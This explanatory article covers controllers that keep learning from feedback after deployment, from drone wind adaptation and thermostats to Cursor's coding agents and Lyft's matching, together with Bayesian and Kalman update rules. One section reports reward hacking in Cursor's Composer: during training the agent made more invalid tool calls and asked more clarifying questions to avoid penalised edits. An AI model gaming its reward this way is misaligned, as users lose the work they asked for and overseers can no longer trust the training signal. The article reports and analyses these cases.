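# Neural controllers that keep learning from feedback after deployment: Bayesian updating and its safety implications

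## What a learned controller is and why it might keep learning after release

A learned controller is a neural network, or a system built on one, that outputs actions or decisions. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. The result is a policy, the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each situation. Deployment is the period when the controller acts for real users or on real equipment.

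Most learned controllers stop learning when they are deployed. Their developers train and test the network, freeze its weights and release it, and make any improvements in the next version. Other controllers keep learning from feedback, which is any information about how an action turned out, such as a position error or a rejected piece of code. Learning as new data arrive, without retraining from scratch, is called continual learning. Bayesian inference, which treats learning as revising a belief in light of evidence, offers one way to work out how much each piece of feedback should change the controller. The size and frequency of these changes matter for safety because tests before release cover only the policy that existed at the time.

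### A drone, a thermostat and a coding agent

Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, flew a four-rotor drone with a controller that maps position, orientation and velocity to a total thrust and three rates of rotation, 50 times a second. The controller receives no direct measurement of the wind, only the drone's recent motion, in which the same command produces different accelerations depending on the wind's direction.

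A thermostat outputs a target temperature, and occupants give it feedback by pressing a button when they feel too hot or too cold. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) installed thermostats in 30 British homes for four weeks, with an experimental energy price that changed every half hour. Two of the three designs learned how much warmth each household wanted at each price. These two used a simple preference model rather than a neural network, which makes the update easy to follow.

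A coding agent is a language model that reads a programmer's request, edits files and runs commands. The code, instructions and tools that turn the model's text into actions are called a harness. The programmer gives feedback by keeping an edit, deleting it or complaining.

A frozen controller can still respond to changes around it. In Xing and colleagues' drone, a second network condenses recent motion into a short code for the current wind, which the policy takes as input. When the wind shifted to a direction covered by the training data, the drone regained its accuracy in about 1 second without changing any weights. A rival method, which fits a new correction to each wind, needed about 5 seconds. Retraining the policy on data from real flights brought a more lasting improvement, cutting the tracking error from about 41 cm to about 9 cm. Retraining also helped after the researchers cut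 a propeller, a fault that is hard to anticipate in simulation. The error fell from 52 cm to 24 cm in two rounds, and eventually to 12 cm.

### Where learning is stored and how often it changes

An update may alter all of a network's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes updates of this kind at the software company Cursor, which uses people's responses to its coding agent to train a new version as often as every five hours.

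Engineers can also freeze most of the network and leave a small part adjustable. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flight in six wind conditions. Its outputs, written φ, describe patterns of aerodynamic force that all winds share. In flight, the controller estimates the force of the present wind as

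$$\hat{f} = \phi\,\hat{a}$$

where â is a set of coefficients that mix the patterns, and it updates only â. The authors gave two reasons for this restriction. A drone's control loop runs at about 100 steps a second, too fast for onboard hardware at that time to retrain a whole network, and changing every weight in flight could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the drone. Average tracking performance improved by 66% over a conventional nonlinear controller and by 35% over the strongest of the adaptive controllers in the comparison. Developers of language models have a similar technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone.

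The third place is outside the weights, usually in text. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) gives the example of CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested such a memory by giving a frozen language model 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and letting it write short rules for itself after every attempt. When the model was told only whether it had passed or failed, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without a memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the ratio was 2.6. The authors work for a company that builds this kind of memory, and the conditions were favourable because the feedback contained no errors and the same requests came back. Much of the higher ratio therefore comes from remembering answers, which makes it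 weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a new request.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, ranks the places a system can store what it learns by their distance from the weights. Writing to the weights takes the most work but makes recall the most reliable. External memory is easy to write to and people can read it, but the agent has to retrieve the right entry at the right moment. Text in the model's current input is even quicker to use but the easiest to lose.

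Updates also differ in frequency. Neural-Fly changes its coefficients at every control step, Cursor changes its weights every few hours, and a conventional developer changes them at each release. A text memory has no fixed schedule, since the agent can revise it during a task or in a batch job afterwards. Less frequent updates leave more time for someone to review a change before it takes effect. Nobody can approve a hundred updates a second, but a thermostat's schedule changes slowly enough for an occupant to approve each change. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a mode in which the owner accepts or rejects each proposed change.

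### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network can lose what it has learned when it trains on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. It trains first on images of 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Without countermeasures, its accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero, because it assigns every image to the most recent pair. The network uses the same weights for all the digits, and training only on 8s and 9s adjusts those weights to reduce the error on 8s and 9s, even if this raises the error on earlier digits.

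One remedy, replay, mixes stored examples of the old digits into the new training data. Another, regularisation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but if the penalty is too strong, the network cannot learn the new task. Researchers call this tension between keeping old abilities (stability) and being able to change (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also describes a loss of plasticity, in which the effects of earlier training accumulate and make a network less and less able to learn anything new. The same paper cautions against treating every drop in performance as forgetting, since a system can retain an ability but fail to determine when to use it.

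Sometimes the user wants the controller to forget. Cossu and colleagues distinguish new data that extend the old, as the later digits do, from new data that contradict them. A thermostat that has learned the habits of a family with office jobs should not keep them once the parents move to night shifts. For such cases, Google offers a reset that erases the learned preferences.

Researchers still disagree about how badly language models forget. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of teaching science questions to a model with 3 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, taught the new task faster but did more damage to earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model itself produces, was slower and preserved more. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that supervised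 fine-tuning forgets far less than earlier studies had reported if engineers choose its settings for retention as well as for the new task. The two results are compatible, because the second paper compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs. Together they suggest that some of the forgetting reported in earlier studies came from careless tuning.

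A controller with frozen weights can still get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept a language model fixed and let it revise its own prompts, memory, skills and routing rules while it worked through six kinds of simulated household task. Some revisions that helped with a new task broke an old one. The researchers compared two gates for accepting revisions. A strict gate rejected any revision that caused a failure on a sample of previously solved cases, and a loose gate had no such limit. Average forgetting was 2.64% under the strict gate and 10.94% under the loose one. Final success rates were 61.74% and 62.98% respectively, practically equal in a test of 134 episodes, so in this experiment the strict gate reduced forgetting with very little loss in final performance.

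### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how a belief should change when evidence arrives: the new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data d,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

P(h) is the prior, the belief before the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the hypothesis, and P(h | d) is the posterior, the belief after the data. The denominator P(d) is the overall probability of the data, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

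In Alan and colleagues' thermostat, h might be "this household wants 20°C at the current price" and d a press of the plus button. The algorithm treats each press as noisy evidence because people also press buttons for temporary reasons. In one of the two learning designs, an occupant might therefore have to press several times to move the target by half a degree, depending on what the model had already learned. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* describes a similar pattern in earlier Nest thermostats, where every adjustment counts at first, but later an occupant has to repeat a change on more than one day before it affects the schedule. Google calls its method weighted pattern recognition and doesn't mention Bayes, but a Bayesian learner with a steady target behaves in much the same way, because one more observation has little effect on a belief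 that already rests on a lot of evidence.

Bayesian updating is useful for continual learning because updates can be chained. As Hou and colleagues put it, the posterior from earlier tasks becomes the prior for the next. Under exact updating, the prior retains the old evidence, so catastrophic forgetting would not arise. Ordinary neural network training carries forward a single setting of the weights, with no record of how firmly the earlier data supported each weight's value.

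### The argument for never stopping

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical score of its actions, called a reward. The usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", is to freeze the policy at release and retrain it when performance falls too low.

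Behdin and colleagues start from an earlier definition, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best possible learners never stop learning. They then describe "measurable deployment", in which the world is too complex for the system to reach an optimal policy with the capacity, time and computing power it has, but a reward signal still arrives after release. No policy the system can reach is then best in every situation, so it can always gain by using the reward to adjust to the current situation. Freezing the policy discards the information in that reward. They cite Cursor's code completion and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders as commercial systems that already learn this way.

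They give four sources of non-stationarity, meaning change over time in the process that produces the data:

- The controller's own actions change its surroundings. A system that keeps recommending one kind of video alters what its viewers like.
- The surroundings change for outside reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or a moving market.
- The goals change. Regulators issue new rules, or the operator's priorities shift, and the reward should then favour different behaviour even if the world has stayed the same.
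- Situations arise that training never covered. The most dangerous are rare events with very bad outcomes, which a system may treat as impossible.

A small simulation illustrates the second source. A controller has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there while friction in the hinge increases. Researchers saved a copy of the policy every 30,000 steps, ran each copy without further learning, and compared the copies with a controller that kept learning. When friction didn't increase, copies saved after learning had converged did as well as the continual learner. When it did increase, the frozen copies lacked the force to raise the rod, while the continual learner stayed near the best attainable performance. The pattern held across 30 runs. The experiment supports the claim in its simplest form, but the learner was a linear model on fixed features, so the result is weak evidence about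 forgetting in a neural network. The reward was also always correct, so the experiment didn't test learning from faulty feedback.

Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed policy suffices when the optimal policy lies within the system's capacity and resources. Their example is a checkers program that has provably solved the game. For less clear cases, they suggest asking whether the system still receives an evaluative signal after release, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. All three answers must be yes before they conclude that freezing the policy gives up performance. The second answer can be no for a while, as with Xing and colleagues' drone, whose frozen policy recognises familiar winds and needs new learning only when something unfamiliar happens.

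The authors also address the objection that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them exhaustively and catalogue their failures before release. They reply that conditions will change after testing, so a fixed policy will either degrade, perhaps dangerously, or need human intervention, and they count both as safety risks. They add that continual learning could help a system adapt to new safety rules, and they advise operators to monitor such a system constantly and keep a fallback policy ready.

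This reply shows that freezing a policy carries its own risks, but not that continual learning carries fewer, and the authors do not compare accidents or failures under the two approaches. Their argument is weakest on human intervention. They concede that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, and object mainly that people, rather than the system, decide when and how it happens. But a person who decides when to retrain can also test the new version and refuse to release it. An operator could accept everything the authors say about a changing world and still want a person to control retraining and release.

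Behdin and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where a reward signal exists and can be trusted, and they note that a worn sensor can corrupt what a system learns. They list click-through rates, revenue and the acceptance of code suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. An acceptance rate reliably records how often programmers accepted suggestions, but the accepted code may have faults that nobody has noticed yet.

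## How feedback from users and operators becomes an update

When a programmer deletes a function that a coding agent wrote, the deletion is at first only an event in an editor. Several programs have to process it before any weight in the agent's network changes. The path usually has six stages, most of which Jackson and colleagues describe for Cursor's coding agent, Composer:

1. The editor logs what the user does after each of the agent's actions, such as keeping an edit or sending a complaint.
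2. A data pipeline converts the logged events into rewards.
3. The training software works out which of the agent's actions each reward belongs to, a problem known as credit assignment.
4. A gradient step changes the weights slightly, so that actions with high rewards become more likely and actions with low rewards less likely.
5. Engineers run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for abilities that have got worse.
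6. If the results are good, the company releases the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), and users' reactions to it become the next batch of data.

Each five-hour pass through these stages uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Users supply only the events, and the operator, the company that runs the system, decides which events to log, how to score each one and which tests a new version must pass.

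### Kinds of feedback

Feedback differs in who supplies it, how soon it arrives and what can make it misleading.

| Feedback | Who supplies it | Typical delay | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating, such as a button press | A user who chooses to respond | Under a second to minutes | Many users never respond, and some respond late |
| Correction, such as a new target temperature | A user or an expert | Seconds to days | A temporary wish can look like a lasting one |
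| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Any user, in the course of normal work | Seconds | People accept faulty work and reject good work |
| Silence | Nobody; the software infers it after a time limit | The length of the limit | Satisfied, distracted and absent users look alike |
| Measured outcome, such as a fare or a position error | A sensor or a transaction record | Milliseconds to hours | Faulty sensors, and outcomes with other causes |

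A correction contains more information than a verdict because it identifies a better action. In Tablan and colleagues' banking test, the agent improved more with corrections than with verdicts alone. But corrections take effort, and Cursor relies mainly on signals that programmers already produce as they work.

Slower feedback can be easier to interpret. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Those users will give feedback less often but will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

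### Accepted suggestions and the policy gradient

Cursor Tab, an older product than Composer, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In many of these cases nobody could know what the programmer will do next, and it is better to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained the model to stay silent in such cases. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

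$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For a different threshold t, an engineer would set the reward for acceptance to 1 − t and the reward for rejection to −t. Cursor's reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This kind of problem is a contextual bandit. The system observes a context s (here, the code and the cursor's position), takes an action a, and receives a reward R(s, a) for that action alone. It never finds out what another action would have earned. Behdin and colleagues write Tab's objective as

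$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, P for the distribution of contexts and π_θ for the policy. Training looks for the weights with the highest average reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change them:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

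The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of action a. Multiplying it by the reward gives an update that makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. Averaging these products over many logged suggestions gives an estimate of the gradient, and the engineers don't need to model why programmers accept or reject suggestions.

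The average must be taken over actions chosen by the policy being trained. These data are called on-policy, and they go out of date as soon as the weights change. Suppose the old version showed suggestion A in 90% of similar situations and suggestion B in 10%, while the new version shows each half the time. The old log contains nine times as many outcomes for A as for B, although the two should now count equally. An engineer can correct for this by multiplying each logged example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is about 0.56 for A and 5 for B. The correction is right on average, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the few examples of B. It also doesn't work for suggestions that the old version never showed.

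Cursor avoids the problem by releasing each new version of Tab and collecting fresh reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Composer's engineers also try to keep their data on-policy or nearly so, and say that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The training method thus favours short cycles, which leave less time for testing.

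The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This helps programmers concentrate, but the reward was designed to raise something close to the accept rate, so the higher rate is weak evidence about the quality of the accepted code.

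RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of the same loop. Its developers could not use a popular training method that compares several answers to the same request, because a live user sees one answer and reacts once. They instead used PPO, which limits how far a single update can move the policy. Because they had too few users, they had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9, overtaking a 32-billion-weight model in the same series. The result suggests that the training method works when the feedback comes from a consistent judge, but it does not show how well it works with programmers' less consistent reactions.

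### Gaps in Composer's reward

Composer performs longer tasks than Tab, and developers normally train such agents on simulated programming problems. Jackson and colleagues also use live data because, they say, it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. They tested the improved Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Counting the edits that stay in the code is better than counting the edits users accept, because it excludes code that a programmer accepts and soon deletes.

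Live training also led to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way the designers did not intend. Composer often has to call tools to do things like read a file or run a command. The engineers originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a genuine attempt risked a negative reward but an invalid call did not, and training made invalid calls more common. The policy gradient can produce this result even though an invalid call earns no reward. Negative rewards make genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, unpenalised actions become more likely. The engineers fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

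In the other case, training favoured asking clarifying questions over making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so code it never wrote could not lower its score. Some questions are useful because requests can be ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function would ever have reversed the incentive. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function until the editing rate was stable.

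Both problems resemble Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing. That reward is deliberate, because a programmer who is typing has not asked for a suggestion and loses little without one. But Composer's users have asked for work, and if any kind of response goes unpenalized, training can teach Composer to use it to avoid the hard parts of that work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but also easier to catch, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which frustrate users immediately. The argument is weaker for behaviour that users like but that doesn't serve them, such as flattery, because nobody complains about it. They say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both of their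 examples it did not.

### Credit for a sequence of actions

A Tab suggestion gets one reaction, so it is clear which action the reaction concerns. Credit assignment is harder when a system takes many actions in a row. Suhr and Artzi (2022) studied this problem in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, using CerealBar, a game in which two players collect sets of matching cards in a simulated 3D world. A person led the game and typed instructions for the other player. A neural network controlled that player and could make it move, turn or stop. The leader could press a button to give it positive or negative feedback at any time.

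The researchers recorded the time of every action and every press. They subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for human reaction time, then matched the press to the action under way at the adjusted time. An action's reward was +1 if it received more positive than negative presses and −1 if it received more negative ones. Actions with a tie or no presses produced no training example.

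Only 63.1% of actions received a reward in this way. People often wait to see where a series of actions is going before judging it, so the researchers gave each action without a reward the reward of the next rewarded action, if there was one within eight steps. This rule, with some exceptions for common mistakes in the feedback, raised the share to 82.2%. About 7% of rewards were wrong both before and after the change.

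Training took place in rounds. After each round the researchers trained the network from scratch on all the data so far, including games between two people. Most of the feedback therefore came from older versions of the policy. To correct for this, they multiplied each example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as in the example of suggestions A and B, but capped the ratio at 1:

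$$c = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\right)$$

The cap prevents a few positive examples from dominating the update. The ratio also limits the effect of negative examples. As an action becomes very unlikely, the gradient of its log-probability grows without bound, but the ratio shrinks at the same rate and cancels the growth.

The share of instructions carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1% over 11 rounds, which comprised 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions. Most of the gain came in the first six rounds. The researchers paid other people to judge accuracy after each round, so the result does not depend on the button presses that trained the agent.

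Some of the improvement came from the players, who learned to give instructions that the agent could follow. To account for this, the researchers ran the original version alongside the final one without telling players which was which. The original now scored 70.4% and the final version 83.6%. The 13.2-point difference is the better estimate of what training contributed. Any company that compares this month's success rate with last year's has the same problem, because its users have changed too.

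A shorter experiment compared several designs over five rounds. Fourth-round accuracy was 76.8% without negative feedback and 81.0% with it. Passing rewards back to earlier actions gave a small early advantage that later disappeared. Button presses were about as useful for training as a similar number of games played by two people, probably because the presses concerned the agent's own current mistakes. An agent that began with a quarter of the usual example games improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, but players rated 2% of its first-round games positively. When a company releases a weak system and relies on users to improve it, early users get poor performance.

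The players had more reason to give careful feedback than people using an ordinary product do. They were paid, they knew that their feedback would train the agent, and better play from the agent helped them to win.

### Measured outcomes and delayed effects

Some effects of an action appear long after it. When the ride-hailing company Lyft matches a driver with a passenger, the match determines where that driver will next be free, and therefore who can get a ride an hour later. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a matching system that learns about these effects from live data. Every few seconds, the system gathers all waiting passengers and available drivers, scores each possible pair, and picks the set of pairs with the highest total score.

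The score depends on an estimate, V(s), of how much a driver in a given place at a given time will earn over the next few hours. After each match, the system updates the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here r is the fare, s′ is where and when the trip will end, d is the trip's duration, γ discounts later earnings, and α is the fraction of the gap that each update closes. Suppose V is $225 in Oakland at 7 am, and a driver there takes a $45 trip to a part of San Francisco where V is $200. Without the discount, the trip implies that being in Oakland was worth $45 + $200 = $245. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by $2 to $227. Waiting counts as a four-second trip with no fare, so values fall where drivers stand idle.

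The system can credit a trip without waiting for the driver's later trips, because V(s′) is a forecast of what those trips will earn. If the forecast is wrong, the error spreads to other estimates until new fares correct it. The values can follow sudden changes. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to normal a few days later.

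V(s) is a weighted sum of values for factors such as location, time and vehicle type. It is not a neural network, because deep learning was considered too opaque to run in real time in such an important system.

Lyft could not evaluate the system with an ordinary A/B test because all its passengers share the same drivers. If the new algorithm handled half the passengers and spread drivers more evenly around a city, the other half would benefit as well, and the comparison would understate the difference. The company instead ran a month-long switchback test, which turns the algorithm on and off for everyone in a region. In a simplified version of the schedule, the algorithm is randomly turned on or off for one hour, the next hour gets the opposite setting, and the following week reverses both. The researchers discarded data from around each switch. Most measures needed two or three hours to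 settle, so testing the full effect required periods of more than four hours.

With the new algorithm on, 13% fewer Lyft requests went without a driver, passengers cancelled 3% less often, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and introduced the system everywhere in late 2021. Behdin and colleagues attribute these gains to learning after release, but the test compared the new system with Lyft's existing algorithm, which did not use these estimates of future earnings. Some of the benefit may have come from planning ahead, which a model trained on past data and then frozen could also have done. Measuring the value of continual learning would require a comparison with such a frozen model.

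### What a reward rule assumes about people

In Bayesian terms, feedback is evidence about whether an action was good. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the feedback is after a good action compared with a bad one. Engineers rarely state these likelihoods when they write a reward rule, but the rule implies an assumption about them.

Suhr and Artzi's rule has a simple interpretation. Suppose each button press matches the true quality of the action with probability q, independently of the other presses, and that good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand. After n₊ positive and n₋ negative presses, Bayes' rule gives

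$$\log \frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{presses})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{presses})} = (n_+ - n_-)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If q is above one half, the rule assigns the more probable label, which is whichever button received more presses. But it discards the strength of the evidence, since one positive press and five positive presses both give a reward of +1. It also treats silence as uninformative, because silence produces no training example. That is correct only if people are equally likely to stay silent after good and bad actions.

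RLinf's software, by contrast, records a rejection when a programmer does anything other than press Tab to accept a suggestion, or does nothing for 10 seconds. Suppose programmers accept 60% of good suggestions and 5% of bad ones, and half of all suggestions are good. When a programmer doesn't accept a suggestion, the probability that it was bad is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. But the software records a definite rejection every time, even if the programmer had only stepped away.

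Composer's broken tool calls fit the same description. By discarding them, the engineers in effect assumed that a broken call was unrelated to how well the agent would perform. That may have been reasonable at first, when broken calls were presumably accidents. But training changed the policy, and therefore the likelihood, by making broken calls more common on tasks where the agent was likely to fail, so the assumption became false.

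Collecting more feedback reduces random error but not systematic error. If programmers often ignore good suggestions when they are busy, a million ignored suggestions will mislead the system in the same way as a thousand, and a Bayesian learner will become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Which deployed systems learn from live use

Most developers still freeze their models at release. Three of the best-documented exceptions update at very different rates:

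| System | What live feedback changes | Time between updates | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's matching | Estimated driver earnings in a linear model | Seconds | Introduced in 2021, described in 2023 |
| Cursor Tab | The weights of a code-completion model | 1.5 to 2 hours | 2025 |
| Cursor's Composer | All the weights of a coding agent | About 5 hours | March 2026 |

The date for Composer comes from *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a news summary. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, completing the $60 billion purchase in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. On November 30, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build and had kept its harness. On December 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok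 Build* a deal to keep OpenAI's models available in the product. The new name and the deal don't show whether Grok Build still updates any model every few hours.

Training before release also contributed much to Cursor's more recent models. The company attributed the improvements in Composer 2.5, from May 2026, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. It trained Grok 4.6, from August, on a wide range of prepared tasks in coding, design and office work. These accounts do not show that Cursor stopped updating its models from live use, since a company can do both. But the detailed evidence for language models that learn from live use comes largely from one company, and the newest of it was about eight months old in December 2026.

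## Bayes' rule as an update rule, and how fast to forget

In Lyft's matching system, each update moves a forecast a fraction α of the way toward the outcome. A larger fraction lets a system adapt faster but makes it more sensitive to errors in the feedback. Engineers can use Bayes' rule to calculate the fraction from the uncertainty of the current estimate and the noise in the feedback. The result also depends on whether they assume that the quantity the system is learning stays fixed, changes gradually or jumps.

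### Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior

Let θ be the quantity to learn and y₁, …, y_t the feedback so far. Applying Bayes' rule to the latest piece of feedback, with all the earlier feedback as background, gives

$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid \theta, y_{1:t-1})\,p(\theta \mid y_{1:t-1})}{p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})}$$

Suppose that anyone who knew θ would learn nothing more about y_t from the earlier feedback. The earlier feedback then drops out of the likelihood, which leaves

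$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:t}) \propto p(y_t \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

The last factor is the previous step's posterior, so the system can discard each piece of feedback after using it. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) shows that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, this step-by-step method ends with the same estimate as fitting all the data at once. The order of the data doesn't affect the result, so the rule cannot give recent feedback more weight than old feedback.

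### The gain

The recursion becomes simple arithmetic when all the distributions are Gaussian. Let the prior have mean m and variance P, and let each piece of feedback y equal θ plus noise with variance R. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their exponents:

$$-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2P}-\frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2R}$$

This is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Collecting the terms gives its variance P′ and mean m′:

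$$\frac{1}{P'}=\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{R},\qquad m'=m+K(y-m),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

The gain K is the fraction of the gap between prediction and observation that the update closes. It is close to 1 when the prior is vague and close to 0 when the feedback is much noisier than the prior.

Suppose a thermostat's prior for a household's preferred temperature has a mean of 20°C and a variance of 4. It treats each correction as a noisy reading of that preference, also with a variance of 4. The occupants keep correcting it to 23°C. The first gain is 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2, which moves the estimate to 21.5°C and halves the variance to 2. The second gain is 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3, which moves the estimate to 22°C, and the third is 1/4, which moves it to 22.25°C. The nth gain is 1/(n + 1), and after 100 corrections the estimate is 22.97°C with a standard deviation of 0.2°C.

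Now the household's wish changes to 19°C. Five corrections to 19 move the estimate by only about 0.19 degrees, to 22.78, and it would take about 100 to bring it down to 21. The estimate's standard deviation is also so small that the household's actual wish is more than 19 standard deviations away. The arithmetic is correct, but the model wrongly assumes that one fixed temperature lies behind all the corrections. This is misspecification, the case in which no setting of the model's parameters describes how the data arise.

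### One average for two periods

*On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of the same failure. A model estimates the mean of a series of noisy numbers, applying the Gaussian update after each one. The first 110 numbers scatter around −1 and the next 110 around +1. The estimate settles near −1, then climbs towards 0, the average of all the data, which fits neither period. In a second version, the first period has 20 numbers and the second has 200, so the average is about 0.8 and fits the first period even worse. Better computation would not help, because the inference is already exact. The paper suggests a mixture model, which can represent two means at once.

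Kessler and colleagues conclude that a misspecified model can forget even under exact inference, while *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that an exact Bayesian learner does not forget, even if its model is misspecified. Both can be true because they define forgetting differently. Kessler and colleagues measure performance on the first period, which does get worse. The theorem in *Forgetting is Everywhere* concerns the consistency of the learner's own predictions. An exact posterior loses no evidence, so the first 110 numbers count as much in the final average as the last 110. Keeping this evidence does not guarantee good performance on old tasks, and if a household's wish has changed, the old evidence keeps the estimate wrong.

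### Process noise and the Kalman filter

The standard remedy is to let θ move. The model now assumes that a small random step separates each value from the one before:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad u_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,Q)$$

Q is the process noise, the uncertainty added at each step because the true quantity may have changed. Each cycle begins with a prediction, which leaves the mean alone and raises the variance from P to P + Q. The update then works as before, but with the larger variance:

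$$K=\frac{P+Q}{P+Q+R},\qquad P'=(1-K)(P+Q)$$

This is the simplest form of the Kalman filter. The full version tracks many quantities at once and can include known rules of motion, such as how position changes with velocity. It is exact Bayesian inference when those rules are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the variances are known. Neural-Fly's updates to its wind coefficients have a similar structure.

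With process noise, the gain no longer shrinks towards zero. It settles where the variance added by each prediction equals the variance removed by each update, which happens when

$$\frac{K^2}{1-K}=\frac{Q}{R}$$

For the thermostat, process noise of 1/3 means that the household's preferred temperature typically drifts by about 0.6°C between corrections. The gain then settles at 0.25. After the change from 23 to 19°C, five corrections close about three quarters of the gap and bring the estimate just below 20°C. But if someone mistakenly enters a temperature 10°C off, the estimate moves by 2.5°C. With no process noise, the same mistake after 100 corrections would have moved it by 0.1°C.

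| Process noise Q | Gain | Gap closed by five corrections | Shift after one correction 10°C off | Typical random error while the wish is steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, after 100 corrections | 0.01 | 5% | 0.1°C | 0.2°C |
| 0.044 | 0.10 | 41% | 1.0°C | 0.5°C |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 76% | 2.5°C | 0.8°C |
| 2 | 0.50 | 97% | 5.0°C | 1.2°C |

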